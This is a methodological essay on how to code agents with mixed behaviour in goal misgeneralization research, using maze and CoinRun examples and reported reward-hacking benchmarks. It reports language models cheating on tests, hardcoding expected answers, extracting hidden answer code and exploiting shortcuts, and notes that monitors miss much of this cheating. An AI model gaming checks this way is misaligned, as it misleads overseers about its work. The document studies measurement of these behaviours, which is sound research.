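The table shows how the label depends on words the definitions leave open. A mouse with a "combined goal" wants the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others.

| Definition | Open term | If 7 out of 10 is good enough | If 7 out of 10 is not good enough |
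|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | "Low" reward | Not goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| Shah and colleagues | "Consistent" with a goal | Not goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization only if a combined goal is allowed |
| Armstrong and colleagues | "Approximately" equal | Not goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization only if a combined goal is allowed |

None of this caused trouble in the papers, because most of their demonstrations are extreme enough that any reasonable threshold gives the same label. It becomes a problem when someone uses the definitions to classify less extreme agents.

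*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that Shah and colleagues also name no reference value for bad performance, although they show a random policy for comparison in two of their examples. The paper proposes two reference values. The baseline value is what the designer would get if no agent were deployed. The orthogonal value is what a course of events unrelated to the designer's preferences would be worth. In a grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. Performance is "η-catastrophic" if it has fallen at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value, so a score of 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic.

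These values were designed with harm in mind, and they don't give "low" a useful meaning for the mouse. The baseline is a maze without a mouse, which yields no reward. Nothing in the game has negative reward, so even a mouse that always ignores the cheese can't do worse than that. The agent that follows its partner to the wrong spheres can do worse than the baseline, because it accumulates negative reward.

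The choice of reference value matters as much as the threshold. If each piece of cheese is worth 10, the mixed mouse averages 7, which is 3 less than the best possible mouse and 7 more than having no mouse. The reference value could also be the average for a random mouse, or for a mouse that always heads for the corner and picks up cheese only by accident.

### Regret instead of a label

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the best possible policy as their reference value and report a number. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is

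G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the average discounted reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. If the cheese is worth 1 and the discount is ignored, the mouse has a regret of 0 in the mazes where it gets the cheese and 1 in those where it goes to the corner. Its average regret over the ten mazes is 0.3.

Average regret depends on which mazes the researcher chooses, but the largest regret on any single maze does not depend on how often each maze comes up. Together, the two measures distinguish agents with the same success rate. For example, a mouse with a 70% chance of getting the cheese in every maze has the same average regret as the mixed mouse, 0.3, but its largest regret is also 0.3, while the mixed mouse's is 1. The largest regret alone would not distinguish the mixed mouse from one that always goes to the corner, since it is 1 for both.

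Neither reward nor regret distinguishes a mouse that gets stuck from one that walks to the corner, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured how much reward their agents would have earned if the proxy had been the goal. High proxy reward and low intended reward together are good evidence that the agent is pursuing the proxy.

Their theorem about rare diverging levels also covers deployment. As before, α is the share of training levels that are diverging, and ε is now the largest shortfall from the best average reward at which training may stop. Suppose a larger share β of deployment levels are diverging, and pursuing the proxy on such a level can reduce the intended reward by more than C. When α is no larger than ε, training can stop at a policy that falls more than βC short of the best intended reward in deployment. The theorem concerns a policy that pursues the proxy at every opportunity,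 so the mixed mouse is not an example of it.

The same reasoning extends to mixed agents, although the paper does not apply it to them. Suppose that going to the corner on a diverging level loses the full reward of 1, and let s be the agent's pursuit share, the fraction of diverging levels on which it pursues the cheese. The agent then loses α(1 − s) on average in training, so training can stop there if α(1 − s) ≤ ε. For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, this gives s ≥ 0.8, so training could stop at an agent that ignores the cheese on a fifth of diverging levels, but not at one that always ignores it. If α is 0.01 or less, any s is possible. On this simple account, mixed agents are to be expected when diverging levels are uncommon but not extremely rare.

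### What the regret experiments found

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three games on 15-by-15 grids. In the first, the proxy is reaching the top-left corner of a maze. In the second, it is reaching a dish, which always holds the cheese in ordinary training levels. In the third, the agent needs keys to open chests, and the proxy is collecting more keys than it can use. The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on 256 levels where the goal and the proxy diverge.

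Standard training on a fixed mix of levels produced goal misgeneralization in the corner and key games until about 10% of the training levels were diverging. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent it. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% made a large difference in CoinRun, so no single share seems to be enough for every game.

The paper also tests an alternative, which is to minimize the largest regret. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, diverging levels have high regret and the adversary selects more of them. The paper proves that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best reward in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. That would rule out the mixed mouse for any ε below 1, because its regret is 1 in some mazes.

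In practice, the methods only approximate this. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods avoided goal misgeneralization when 1% of levels were diverging. The strongest one, which edits promising levels and calculates the best possible reward exactly, worked in all three games at every positive α tested. A version that estimated the best possible reward from the agent's past scores did worse than standard training in the key game. The agent rarely gets a high score by luck on levels with many keys and few chests, so the estimate misses much of the regret.

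One of their charts comes close to a full description of a mixed agent. They moved the cheese to 122 positions in a single maze layout and coloured each position by the agent's average reward when the cheese was there. As α increased or the training method improved, the agent succeeded at a larger share of the positions. The chart covers only one layout and one of eight training runs for each method, but it shows where the agent gets the cheese and where it doesn't, without requiring a definition of "low".

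## Rules for coding a mixed agent

A map of the positions where a mouse gets the cheese describes the mouse well, but a collection of cases usually has room for only one entry per agent. A coding rule is a stated procedure for turning an agent's recorded behaviour into that entry, which may be a label or a number. Two people who apply different rules to the same records can reach opposite entries without either making a mistake.

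The rules are easiest to compare using one invented mouse that runs 300 mazes, all of them diverging situations. The mouse goes to the cheese in 95 of the 100 mazes where the cheese is near the top-right corner, 70 of the 100 where it is at a medium distance, and 20 of the 100 where it is far away. In the remaining mazes, the mouse goes to the corner. That makes 185 runs to the cheese and 115 to the corner. The chance rate is 5%.

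| Coding rule | Entry for this mouse | Question the rule suits |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of diverging situations | Intended | What does the agent usually do? |
| "Proxy" if it ever pursues the proxy | Proxy | Could the agent pursue the proxy at all? |
| "Intended" if it pursues the target above chance | Intended | Does the target influence the agent at all? |
| Fixed threshold, here 90% | Proxy | Is the agent reliable enough for a particular use? |
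| Pursuit share | 0.62 | How often will it pursue the target in situations like these? |
| Separate "mixed" class | Mixed | Which agents need a closer look? |
| Exclusion of mixed agents | No entry | How do the clear cases divide? |
| Profile | 0.95 near, 0.70 middling, 0.20 far | What does the agent's choice depend on? |

### Three simple labels

The majority rule describes an agent's usual behaviour fairly well, but it gives the same label to an agent that pursues the proxy in 49% of situations and one that never does. It can also fail to produce a label when some runs end at neither target. If a mouse goes to the cheese in 45 mazes, goes to the corner in 40 and gets stuck in 15, neither target has a majority unless the researcher leaves out the 15 runs where it got stuck.

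Coding an agent as "proxy" if it ever pursues the proxy suits worst-case safety questions, where a single trip to the corner might be a disaster despite 185 successes. However, the label depends on the number of tests. An agent that pursues the proxy in 1% of diverging situations has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 10 tests, and about a 95% chance in 300. A clean record therefore means little without the number of tests. Even 300 clean tests are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 1%.

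This rule also gives very different agents the same label. Language models sometimes "reward hack", which means they raise their score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Reward hacking is not always goal misgeneralization, but the score acts as the proxy and the records look much the same. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with low but non-zero rates for several others. Under this rule, GPT-4o, at 0.9%, would get the same "proxy" label as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The majority rule would label all of these models "intended".

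The above-chance rule is at least as lenient. The ordinary CoinRun agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested counts as intended even though it ran past coins, because 50,000 levels are enough to confirm its small lead over a program that cannot see coins. On 100 levels, the sampling error would be about 7 points, roughly twice the lead, so the same agent would probably fail the test. With enough levels, an agent counts as intended if the coin influences it even slightly, or if it has any extra skill that the chance rate does not account for.

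### Where to put a threshold

A threshold makes most sense when it is based on a decision, such as whether to use the agent. If each pursuit of the target brings a benefit B, each pursuit of the proxy does harm H, and s is the pursuit share, then using the agent does more good than harm on average when sB > (1 − s)H, or s > H/(B + H). If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 0.9. Users with a different ratio of harm to benefit need a different threshold, so a threshold built into a shared collection will be wrong for many of its users.

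Medical statisticians have argued for decades about splitting a continuous measure into two categories. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* says that doctors need categories to make decisions but that statistical analysis does not require them. It adds that using only two categories loses the most information and that results can change with the cut-off. Picking the cut-off that gives the most impressive result introduces bias, but fixing one in advance, such as the median, does not.

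Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, made the same objection to a cancer study that had derived its cut-off from its own data. He noted that many statisticians prefer three or more groups, which can reveal a nonlinear trend. For example, the invented mouse's rate falls by 25 points between near and middling cheese and by 50 points between middling and far cheese. Splitting the mazes into only "near" and "far" would hide this difference.

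The loss of information can be large. *Checking assumptions*, an article on sex and gender in health research, gives the example of two variables with bell-shaped distributions and a correlation of 0.4. Splitting one of them at its median loses as much statistical power as discarding 36% of the data. This is because, for a bell curve, the split multiplies the correlation by √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the useful information falls to the square of that, about 64%. Splitting off only the top tenth would leave about 34%.

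A researcher testing whether a larger training block makes mice pursue the cheese more often would face this loss after replacing each network's pursuit share with a label. The exact percentages probably don't carry over, since the pursuit shares of trained agents need not follow a bell curve. If nearly every agent pursues only one target, a cutoff anywhere in the middle loses almost nothing, because the loss comes from the mixed agents.

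The label is also unstable when the threshold is close to an agent's measured share. The invented mouse goes to the cheese in 61.7% of its mazes, with a sampling error of about 2 points. If the threshold were 60%, repeating the whole test would have about a one-in-five chance of changing the label.

### The share depends on the test mazes

The pursuit share needs no threshold and is the natural choice for forecasting average behaviour. If the mouse faces 1,000 more mazes drawn in the same way, it should go to the cheese in about 617 of them.

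The phrase "drawn in the same way" matters a great deal. The share is a weighted average,

S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃,

where each r is the mouse's rate in one kind of maze and each w is the fraction of test mazes of that kind. The rates belong to the mouse and the weights to whoever chose the mazes. In the table, the mouse keeps its rates of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.20, and only the mix of mazes changes.

| Test mazes | Near | Middling | Far | Pursuit share | Majority label |
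|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.62 | Intended |
| Mostly far | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.38 | Proxy |
| Mostly near | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.83 | Intended |

A tester could produce any pursuit share from 0.20 to 0.95 by choosing which mazes to include. If near and middling mazes are equally common, the majority label changes once far mazes make up more than 52% of the test. A pursuit share therefore depends on both the agent and the test distribution, and is incomplete if reported without that distribution.

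The same thing happens with language models. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on improving predictions on synthetic data tables. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the score on a visible test set but failed on a hidden one. In the first kind of task, the same users or devices appeared in the training and test data, so the agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. In the second, the training data contained near-copies of the test rows. In the third, the answers were random, so an honest agent could only report that there was nothing to learn.

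The rate of reward hacking was 82.5% in the first kind of task, 72.5% in the second and 16.3% in the third, the coin-flip task. The headline rate of 57.1% is the average with equal weights. Without the coin-flip task, it rises to 77.5%. If coin-flip tasks made up 70% of the benchmark, and the first and second kinds 10% and 20%, the average would be 34%, and reward hacking would no longer be the majority behavior.

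Changing the instructions can also change an agent's label. When Prasad and colleagues added a warning against such shortcuts, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Under the majority rule, GPT-5.4's label would change from proxy to intended and DeepSeek V4 Pro's would stay proxy, although each rate is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found even larger differences. They altered the tests that come with programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. A model could then pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks adapted from repairs to real software, but on only 2.9% of tasks adapted from short algorithm problems. On a version of the algorithm problems with openly contradictory tests, changing the wording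 of the prompt lowered its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. GPT-5 therefore has no single cheating rate that a collection could record.

For a forecast, the weights should come from the situations the agent will meet in use. Often nobody knows these, and then the forecast should be a range. For the invented mouse, the range is 0.20 to 0.95, or 0.38 to 0.83 if the three mixes in the table are the only plausible ones.

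### A class in the middle

With a separate "mixed" class, the mouse doesn't have to be coded as pursuing one target or the other, but the class needs two thresholds instead of one. If "mixed" covers any agent that has pursued both targets at least once, it includes agents that go to the cheese 1% of the time and agents that do so 99% of the time. More testing also moves agents into the class, since a single exception is enough. Thresholds such as 5% and 95% reduce both problems, although they are arbitrary.

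An intermediate category can preserve a real difference between agents. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems with visible tests that were easy to cheat on. They counted writing the expected answers into the program as reward hacking, but put programs that exploit patterns in the tests without solving the general problem in a separate category, "heuristic solutions". An example is a program that computes the answer properly for small inputs and returns 0 for every large one.

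On 145 clearly stated problems, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote in the expected answers on 3 and gave heuristic solutions on 30. OpenAI's Codex did each of these once. If heuristic solutions count as honest attempts, Claude Code cheated 3 times and Codex once, a difference that could easily be luck. If they count as cheating, the totals are 33 and 2. Reporting heuristic solutions as a separate class lets readers decide how to count them.

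Gabor and colleagues also separated out nine ambiguous problems, whose tests reject some correct answers. Codex hardcoded the expected answers on 4 of these 9, compared with 1 of the 145 clear problems. With only nine problems, the true rate on ambiguous problems could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%, but it is very unlikely to be as low as the rate on clear ones.

Leaving mixed agents out of a collection avoids disputes over how to label them. This is reasonable for comparing only the clearest cases, for instance to study how the agents' networks differ internally. It is a poor rule for forecasting, because the next agent may well be mixed.

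### What happens to runs that match neither target

Researchers also exclude individual runs, and a well-known measure for image classifiers shows the risk. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. These pictures are diverging situations for a classifier. If it gives the shape's label n_s times and the texture's label n_t times, its shape bias is

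n_s / (n_s + n_t).

ResNet-50, a widely used network, had a shape bias of 22.1%, compared with 95.9% for people. The formula drops every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Geirhos and colleagues showed the proportion of matching answers in small charts beside the main results, but the shape bias does not reflect that proportion.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same shape-bias score as one with 80% and 20%, even though the first hardly recognizes anything. They also found that a group of standard networks, choosing among all the labels they had learned, matched the shape on an average of 4% of pictures and the texture on 21%, so three answers in four matched neither. When the researchers allowed only the benchmark's own classes, the averages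 rose to 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages rose from 16% to 40%.

A mouse that gets stuck is like a classifier that matches neither cue. Excluding runs changes the test distribution whenever failures are more common in some contexts than others. Suppose the invented mouse had gone to the corner in only 20 of the 100 far mazes and got stuck in 60. Dropping the stuck runs would raise its corner rate from 20% to 50% in far mazes, and from 62% to 77% (185 of 240) overall. Part of the overall rise comes from a change in the mix of mazes, since far mazes would make up a sixth of the runs instead of a third.

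Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a network forced to choose between two cues may follow the texture only because it is more conspicuous. In these pictures, the texture fills the background as well as the object. They instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary pictures. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape (the form of an object's parts). On this test, the network relies much more on local shape than on texture.

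This criticism applies to mazes as well. A situation where the two targets diverge shows which one the agent pursues, which is what most coding rules require. It doesn't show how much the agent depends on each target when they agree. To measure that, a researcher would have to remove one target and leave the other in place, as DeepMind's invisible-coin test did.

### Three time horizons for one model

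METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of unwanted runs can matter. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

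| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although they come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure is useful for finding out which tasks the model will complete in the permitted way. It may underrate the model's skill, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes by any means, which is weak evidence of its ability to do the work.

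Discarding runs works only if the remaining runs resemble the discarded ones. Here it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Another measure may have a similar bias. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in text-based games and reported each model's "hack-free win rate", which covers only games in which the model didn't hack. Most models hacked more as the games became harder, so the remaining games are probably easier than average, which would make the win rate overstate honest skill on the full set.

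It is sometimes right to exclude runs in which the agent did little work. Prasad and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 logged no experiments in 99 of 178 runs. It reward hacked in 20.8% of all runs, by far the lowest rate of the seven agents, but in 46.8% of runs with at least one experiment, close to GPT-5.4's 50.0%. An agent that barely attempts a task has little opportunity to hack it, so the higher rate better describes how Kimi K2.5 behaves when it works. The lower rate is still the better one for forecasting how often it will submit a hacked solution. Publishing both rates, with the number of runs without experiments, serves both purposes.

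### A rate for each context

A profile lists the agent's rate in each kind of situation. It is the best rule for explaining what training produced, because an explanation has to account for the pattern. "The mouse learned to respond to cheese near the corner" fits a mouse with rates of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.20, but not one with a rate of 0.62 everywhere, although both have the same pursuit share. A profile also shows the worst rate and can be used to calculate the share for a new mix of the same contexts, but it can't be recovered from a label or an overall share.

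The researcher must choose the contexts, preferably before looking at the results, and each extra context leaves fewer runs for the others. With 100 runs, a rate of 0.70 has a sampling error of about 5 percentage points. Dividing the 300 mazes into 30 contexts would leave 10 runs in each and raise the error to about 14 points. Researchers can avoid this problem by assuming that the rate changes smoothly with distance and fitting a curve, as Mini and colleagues did with logistic regression for network 5.

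A profile also gives no information about contexts that nobody tested. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave four language models a goal in a simulated stock-trading job, such as minimizing carbon emissions, and then sent them messages that favoured a competing goal. All four drifted to some degree. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) later found that most newer models resist this pressure, but that many drift when they continue from a record of decisions by a weaker agent that had already drifted. A profile that covered only the first kind of pressure would have made these models look almost fully reliable.

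Arike and colleagues score drift on a scale instead of assigning labels. They measure what share of its budget a model invests in line with its goal, and compare an undisturbed run with a run under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift score is 0.2. A separate score covers inaction, such as failing to sell shares that conflict with the goal. Similarly, a coder could record a mouse's runs that stop short separately from its runs to the corner.

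The researchers score each model on 20 pairs of runs and set a pair's score to zero whenever the share rises under pressure. Doing this before averaging biases the result upwards. A model with no real drift, whose share rises by 0.1 in half the pairs and falls by 0.1 in the other half, would average 0.05. Averaging the raw differences first would give zero. Rounding or labelling single runs before averaging them can create a false effect in the same way.

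### Decisions, episodes, agents and recipes

Even after the researcher has chosen a rule, the result depends on what they count. In another invented example, a laboratory trains ten mice in the same way, changing only the random seed. Six behave exactly like the mouse above, and four always go to the corner. All ten run the same 300 mazes. Each of the six turns towards the cheese at the decision square in 200 mazes, but wanders away in 15 of those 200.

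| Unit | Coded as intended | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision at the decision square | 1,200 of 3,000 | 40% |
| Episode | 1,110 of 3,000 | 37% |
| Agent, by the majority of its episodes | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Recipe, by the majority of its agents | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Decisions are the best unit for studying what a network responds to, because the mouse's later wandering does not affect them. Episodes are better for forecasting how often these ten mice will fetch the cheese. Someone about to train an eleventh mouse by the same recipe should count agents, and someone comparing training methods should count recipes. Each step from episodes to agents to recipes discards detail and, in this case, makes the result look better.

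The number of independent observations also depends on the unit. Treating the 3,000 episodes as independent gives a sampling error of less than 1 point on the 37%. But an estimate of what this recipe usually produces rests on only ten observations, one per mouse, and they differ widely. The sampling error is then about 10 points, and running the same ten mice through more mazes would hardly reduce it.

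Published rates sometimes mix units. Roth and colleagues count wins per game but hacks per "trajectory", a series of consecutive games that the model remembers. A trajectory counts as hacked if it contains at least one hack. In their main comparison of models, a trajectory has three games and the average hack rate is 17.2%. The rate per game could be as low as 5.7%, if each hacked trajectory contained a single hack, or as high as 17.2%, if the model hacked in all three games. In a separate experiment with ten word games in a row, models that hacked once almost always did so again, which suggests that the per-game rate is above 5.7%.

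### Agreement between coders

A program can code a maze run from the map and the mouse's path. Other cases need judgement, such as whether a CoinRun character swerved towards a coin or whether a piece of code cheats. Two coders should judge these cases independently, and the researcher should report how often they agree.

Raw agreement can mislead, because coders who almost always choose the same label will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

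κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each coder kept the same overall proportions but assigned labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than luck would produce.

Prasad and colleagues used two language models as judges, which agreed on 93.6% of runs (kappa 0.87). On the coin-flip task, one judge found reward hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%, and kappa fell to 0.52. Judges with those proportions would agree on about 72% of runs by chance, so a kappa of 0.52 corresponds to raw agreement of about 87%, even though one judge found almost twice as much hacking as the other. The instructions to the judges were also most delicate on this task, because reading the forbidden answers counted as hacking only if the submitted solution used them.

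Coders can also check the test situations themselves. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in pictures from the older benchmark and from their own. For textures, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was only 0.29 in the older pictures, compared with 0.80 in the new ones. If people can't agree on which texture a picture contains, a network's failure to name it is poor evidence about the network's preferences. Two people could do a similar check in CoinRun by deciding whether each level is a diverging situation before either sees what the agent did.

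Coders with high agreement can still assign wrong labels if they make the same mistakes. Zhong and colleagues could check labels for accuracy because every pass in their benchmark is known to be cheating. Language models acting as monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the algorithm problems but only 42–65% on the software repairs. Such a gap can distort an agent's profile. If an agent cheated in 40% of runs in both contexts, and the monitor caught 88% of the cheating in one and 50% in the other, the recorded rates would be 35% and 20%, and the profile would wrongly show that the agent's cheating depends on context.

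### A minimum record for each case

No single rule suits every purpose, so an entry in a collection should give readers enough information to apply their own. Six items are enough for most of the rules: the test distribution, the chance rate, the rate in each context with the number of runs, the runs that reached neither target, the number of independently trained agents, and the coding rule behind any label. The table shows how much of this information is available for two of the best-documented agents.

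| Item | Maze network 5 (Mini and colleagues) | Ordinary CoinRun agent (Armstrong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Test distribution | 5,239 random mazes with a decision square; accounts differ on whether any had cheese in the training block | 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place |
| Chance rate | Not measured, probably low | 55.50%, from a program less skilled than the agent |
| Rate by context | Regression coefficients, but no rates | Not reported |
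| Failures | Not separated from runs to the corner | Not separated from runs to the wall |
| Number of agents | One, with smaller samples for related networks | One |
| Rule behind the main figure | Reached the cheese: 71.4% | Took the coin: 59.13% |

Mini and colleagues released their data and code, so someone could probably calculate the missing per-context rates for network 5 without any new training.

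## How the coding rule changes a tally of documented cases

Most documented agents are described in less detail than network 5 or the ordinary CoinRun agent. Researchers often describe an agent's behaviour in a few sentences and a chart, so coding it means deciding which classification a word like "usually" justifies.

The tally covers nine published cases. Langosco and colleagues describe four: CoinRun, Keys and Chests, and two maze games, Maze I (with the cheese) and Maze II (with the yellow line). Shah and colleagues describe the other five: Monster Gridworld, Tree Gridworld, Gopher's evaluation of expressions, the agent that follows a partner, and the language model InstructGPT. Neither team coded its cases under the rules in the previous section, so the entries and percentages below are a worked exercise based on their descriptions.

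Researchers published these cases because the agents misgeneralized, and Shah and colleagues say they deliberately designed many of theirs to do so. The tally therefore shows how much the coding rule matters, not how often trained agents misgeneralize. To estimate that frequency, Shah and colleagues would like researchers to vary features that stay fixed during training and count what fraction of these changes leads to misgeneralization.

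### A yellow gem and a red line

In Maze II, a mouse trained to reach a yellow line has to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, or about 91 times. This count excludes mazes where the mouse had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

The exclusion is sensible, because a mouse heading for the gem would touch the line in those mazes anyway. The same problem arises when the gem lies on the way to the line, but Langosco and colleagues do not mention leaving those mazes out. If those mazes were counted, they raised the gem's share without showing which one the mouse preferred.

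The mouse also could not always see both objects. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* found that shrinking the image to the size the network receives made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. If these are independent, both objects are visible in 40% of mazes, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. A mouse that heads for whatever it can see, with no preference between the two, would reach the gem first in about 65% of mazes (20 + 40 + 5), compared with about 85% for a mouse that always prefers a visible gem.

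The observed 89% is close to the figure for a consistent gem-seeker, so poor visibility probably does not explain the preference. However, poor visibility may have left the mouse with no real choice in many of the 102 runs.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the mouse to collect lines and not gems. If the designers had wanted it to collect yellow objects, the same 91 runs would be successes. The tally treats the line as the intended target.

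### More keys than chests

In Keys and Chests, an agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. Only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, so every key is worth fetching. The test mazes have twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys are useless.

The trained agent still goes out of its way to collect all the keys before it opens the last chest. The top-right corner of the screen displays the keys it has already collected, and the agent occasionally spends the rest of the episode trying to collect those too. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests".

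The keys-and-chests paper does not report how often the agent makes either kind of choice. It charts the average reward, which is much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes, but this is a poor substitute for that rate. The number of keys limits how many chests the agent can open in training, while the number of chests limits it in testing, so even a perfect agent could earn different amounts in the two.

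The behaviour may also not show up in the reward at all. An agent that fetches every useless key and then opens every chest collects the full reward, but later. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a detour of 50 steps lowers the value of a chest by about 5%. A researcher coding this agent would need to record what it did each time it already had enough keys for the remaining chests.

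### A partner that leads the wrong way

"Cultural Transmission" is Shah and colleagues' name for the case of the agent that follows its partner to coloured spheres. In training, the partner sometimes disappears partway through an episode, so the agent learns to follow it and remember the route. The agent earns no reward for following, but a side task trains its network to predict where the partner is.

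The researchers tested the agent with a partner that knows the right order, one that moves at random, and one that always goes to a wrong sphere next. Each test consisted of 100 episodes in a new world with five spheres. They chart the average scores and report that, with the misleading partner, the agent does far worse than a random policy. A random policy, like standing still, would usually earn 0 or 1. The agent also received its past reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to change its behavior.

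An average score does not translate directly into a pursuit share. Suppose that following the partner for a whole episode earns −10 and finding the right order earns +5 (both invented numbers). An average of −7 could come from an agent that follows the partner in 80% of episodes, or from an agent that follows the partner for most of every episode and then stops. Both agents mostly follow the partner, so the average is enough to apply the majority rule but not to calculate an exact share.

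### A harmful answer

Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT only as a possible example. OpenAI developed it by further training its language model GPT-3 on human preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gives detailed advice. GPT-3 responds to the same prompt with a list of similar questions, so InstructGPT's tendency to answer probably comes from the further training.

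Shah and colleagues speculate that this training used mostly innocent questions, for which an informative answer is also harmless. The model could then have learned the proxy "give an informative answer".

However, OpenAI told the people who compared answers during training to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. If they did, the reward was badly specified and this is not goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed, in a personal communication to Shah and colleagues, that the ratings were noisy, with some people preferring the harmful answer and others rejecting it. Shah and colleagues consider the question unresolved.

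### Coding the nine cases

The table applies four of the rules to each case. "Not determinable" means that the published description lacks the information the rule needs.

| Case | Intended target / proxy | "Proxy" if it ever pursues the proxy | Majority of diverging situations | "Intended" if above chance | Separate mixed class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin / right-hand end | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy |
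| Maze I | Cheese / top-right corner | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy |
| Maze II | Line / yellow object | Proxy | Proxy | Not determinable | Mixed |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests / collect keys | Proxy | Proxy | Not determinable | Mixed |
| Monster Gridworld | Shields only while monsters remain / shields always | Proxy | Not determinable | Not determinable | Mixed |
| Tree Gridworld | Chop sustainably / chop fast | Proxy | Not determinable | Intended | Mixed |
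| Evaluating Expressions | Ask only when necessary / always ask first | Proxy | Proxy | Not determinable | Proxy |
| Cultural Transmission | Right order / follow partner | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy |
| InstructGPT | Helpful and harmless / informative even if harmful | Proxy | Not determinable | Not determinable | Not determinable |

Under the **ever pursues the proxy** rule, one clear episode is enough for the label, and every case has at least one. InstructGPT's entry is provisional because the case does not belong in the table if the ratings favoured the harmful answer.

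Under the majority rule, only Maze II can be coded from a published rate. The other five "proxy" entries are based on descriptions. The CoinRun agent "generally" ignores the coin, the Maze I mouse ignores the cheese, and the Keys and Chests agent "routinely" collects all the keys first. Gopher typically asks a pointless question when an expression has no unknowns, the only kind of expression where the two goals diverge. The partner-following agent's score is too low for an agent that usually found the right order.

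Shah and colleagues count the apples and shields that agents collected in Monster Gridworld, but not how often an agent chose one over the other. The Tree Gridworld agent first destroys its trees and later conserves them, so its majority label depends on which part of its training a coder includes. The InstructGPT case consists of a single answer from the model.

The above-chance rule requires a chance rate, which most of the cases lack. Nobody measured how often a mouse heading for the gem happens to reach the red line, how many chests a key collector opens in passing, or how many apples an agent that always prefers shields eats on the way. Gopher's chance rate is zero, because a model that always asks first never answers immediately. Gopher would therefore count as "intended" with even a tiny probability of an immediate answer, but Shah and colleagues report these probabilities only in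 a chart.

CoinRun is coded as "proxy" because the DeepMind agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible. A coder who relied on Armstrong and colleagues' measured 3.63-point lead would code it as "intended". For Maze I, the evidence is Mini and colleagues' report that network 1 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 block. The partner-following agent does worse than chance. The Tree Gridworld agent is coded as "intended" because by the end of training it holds back from chopping when trees are scarce, which neither a random agent nor a greedy one would do.

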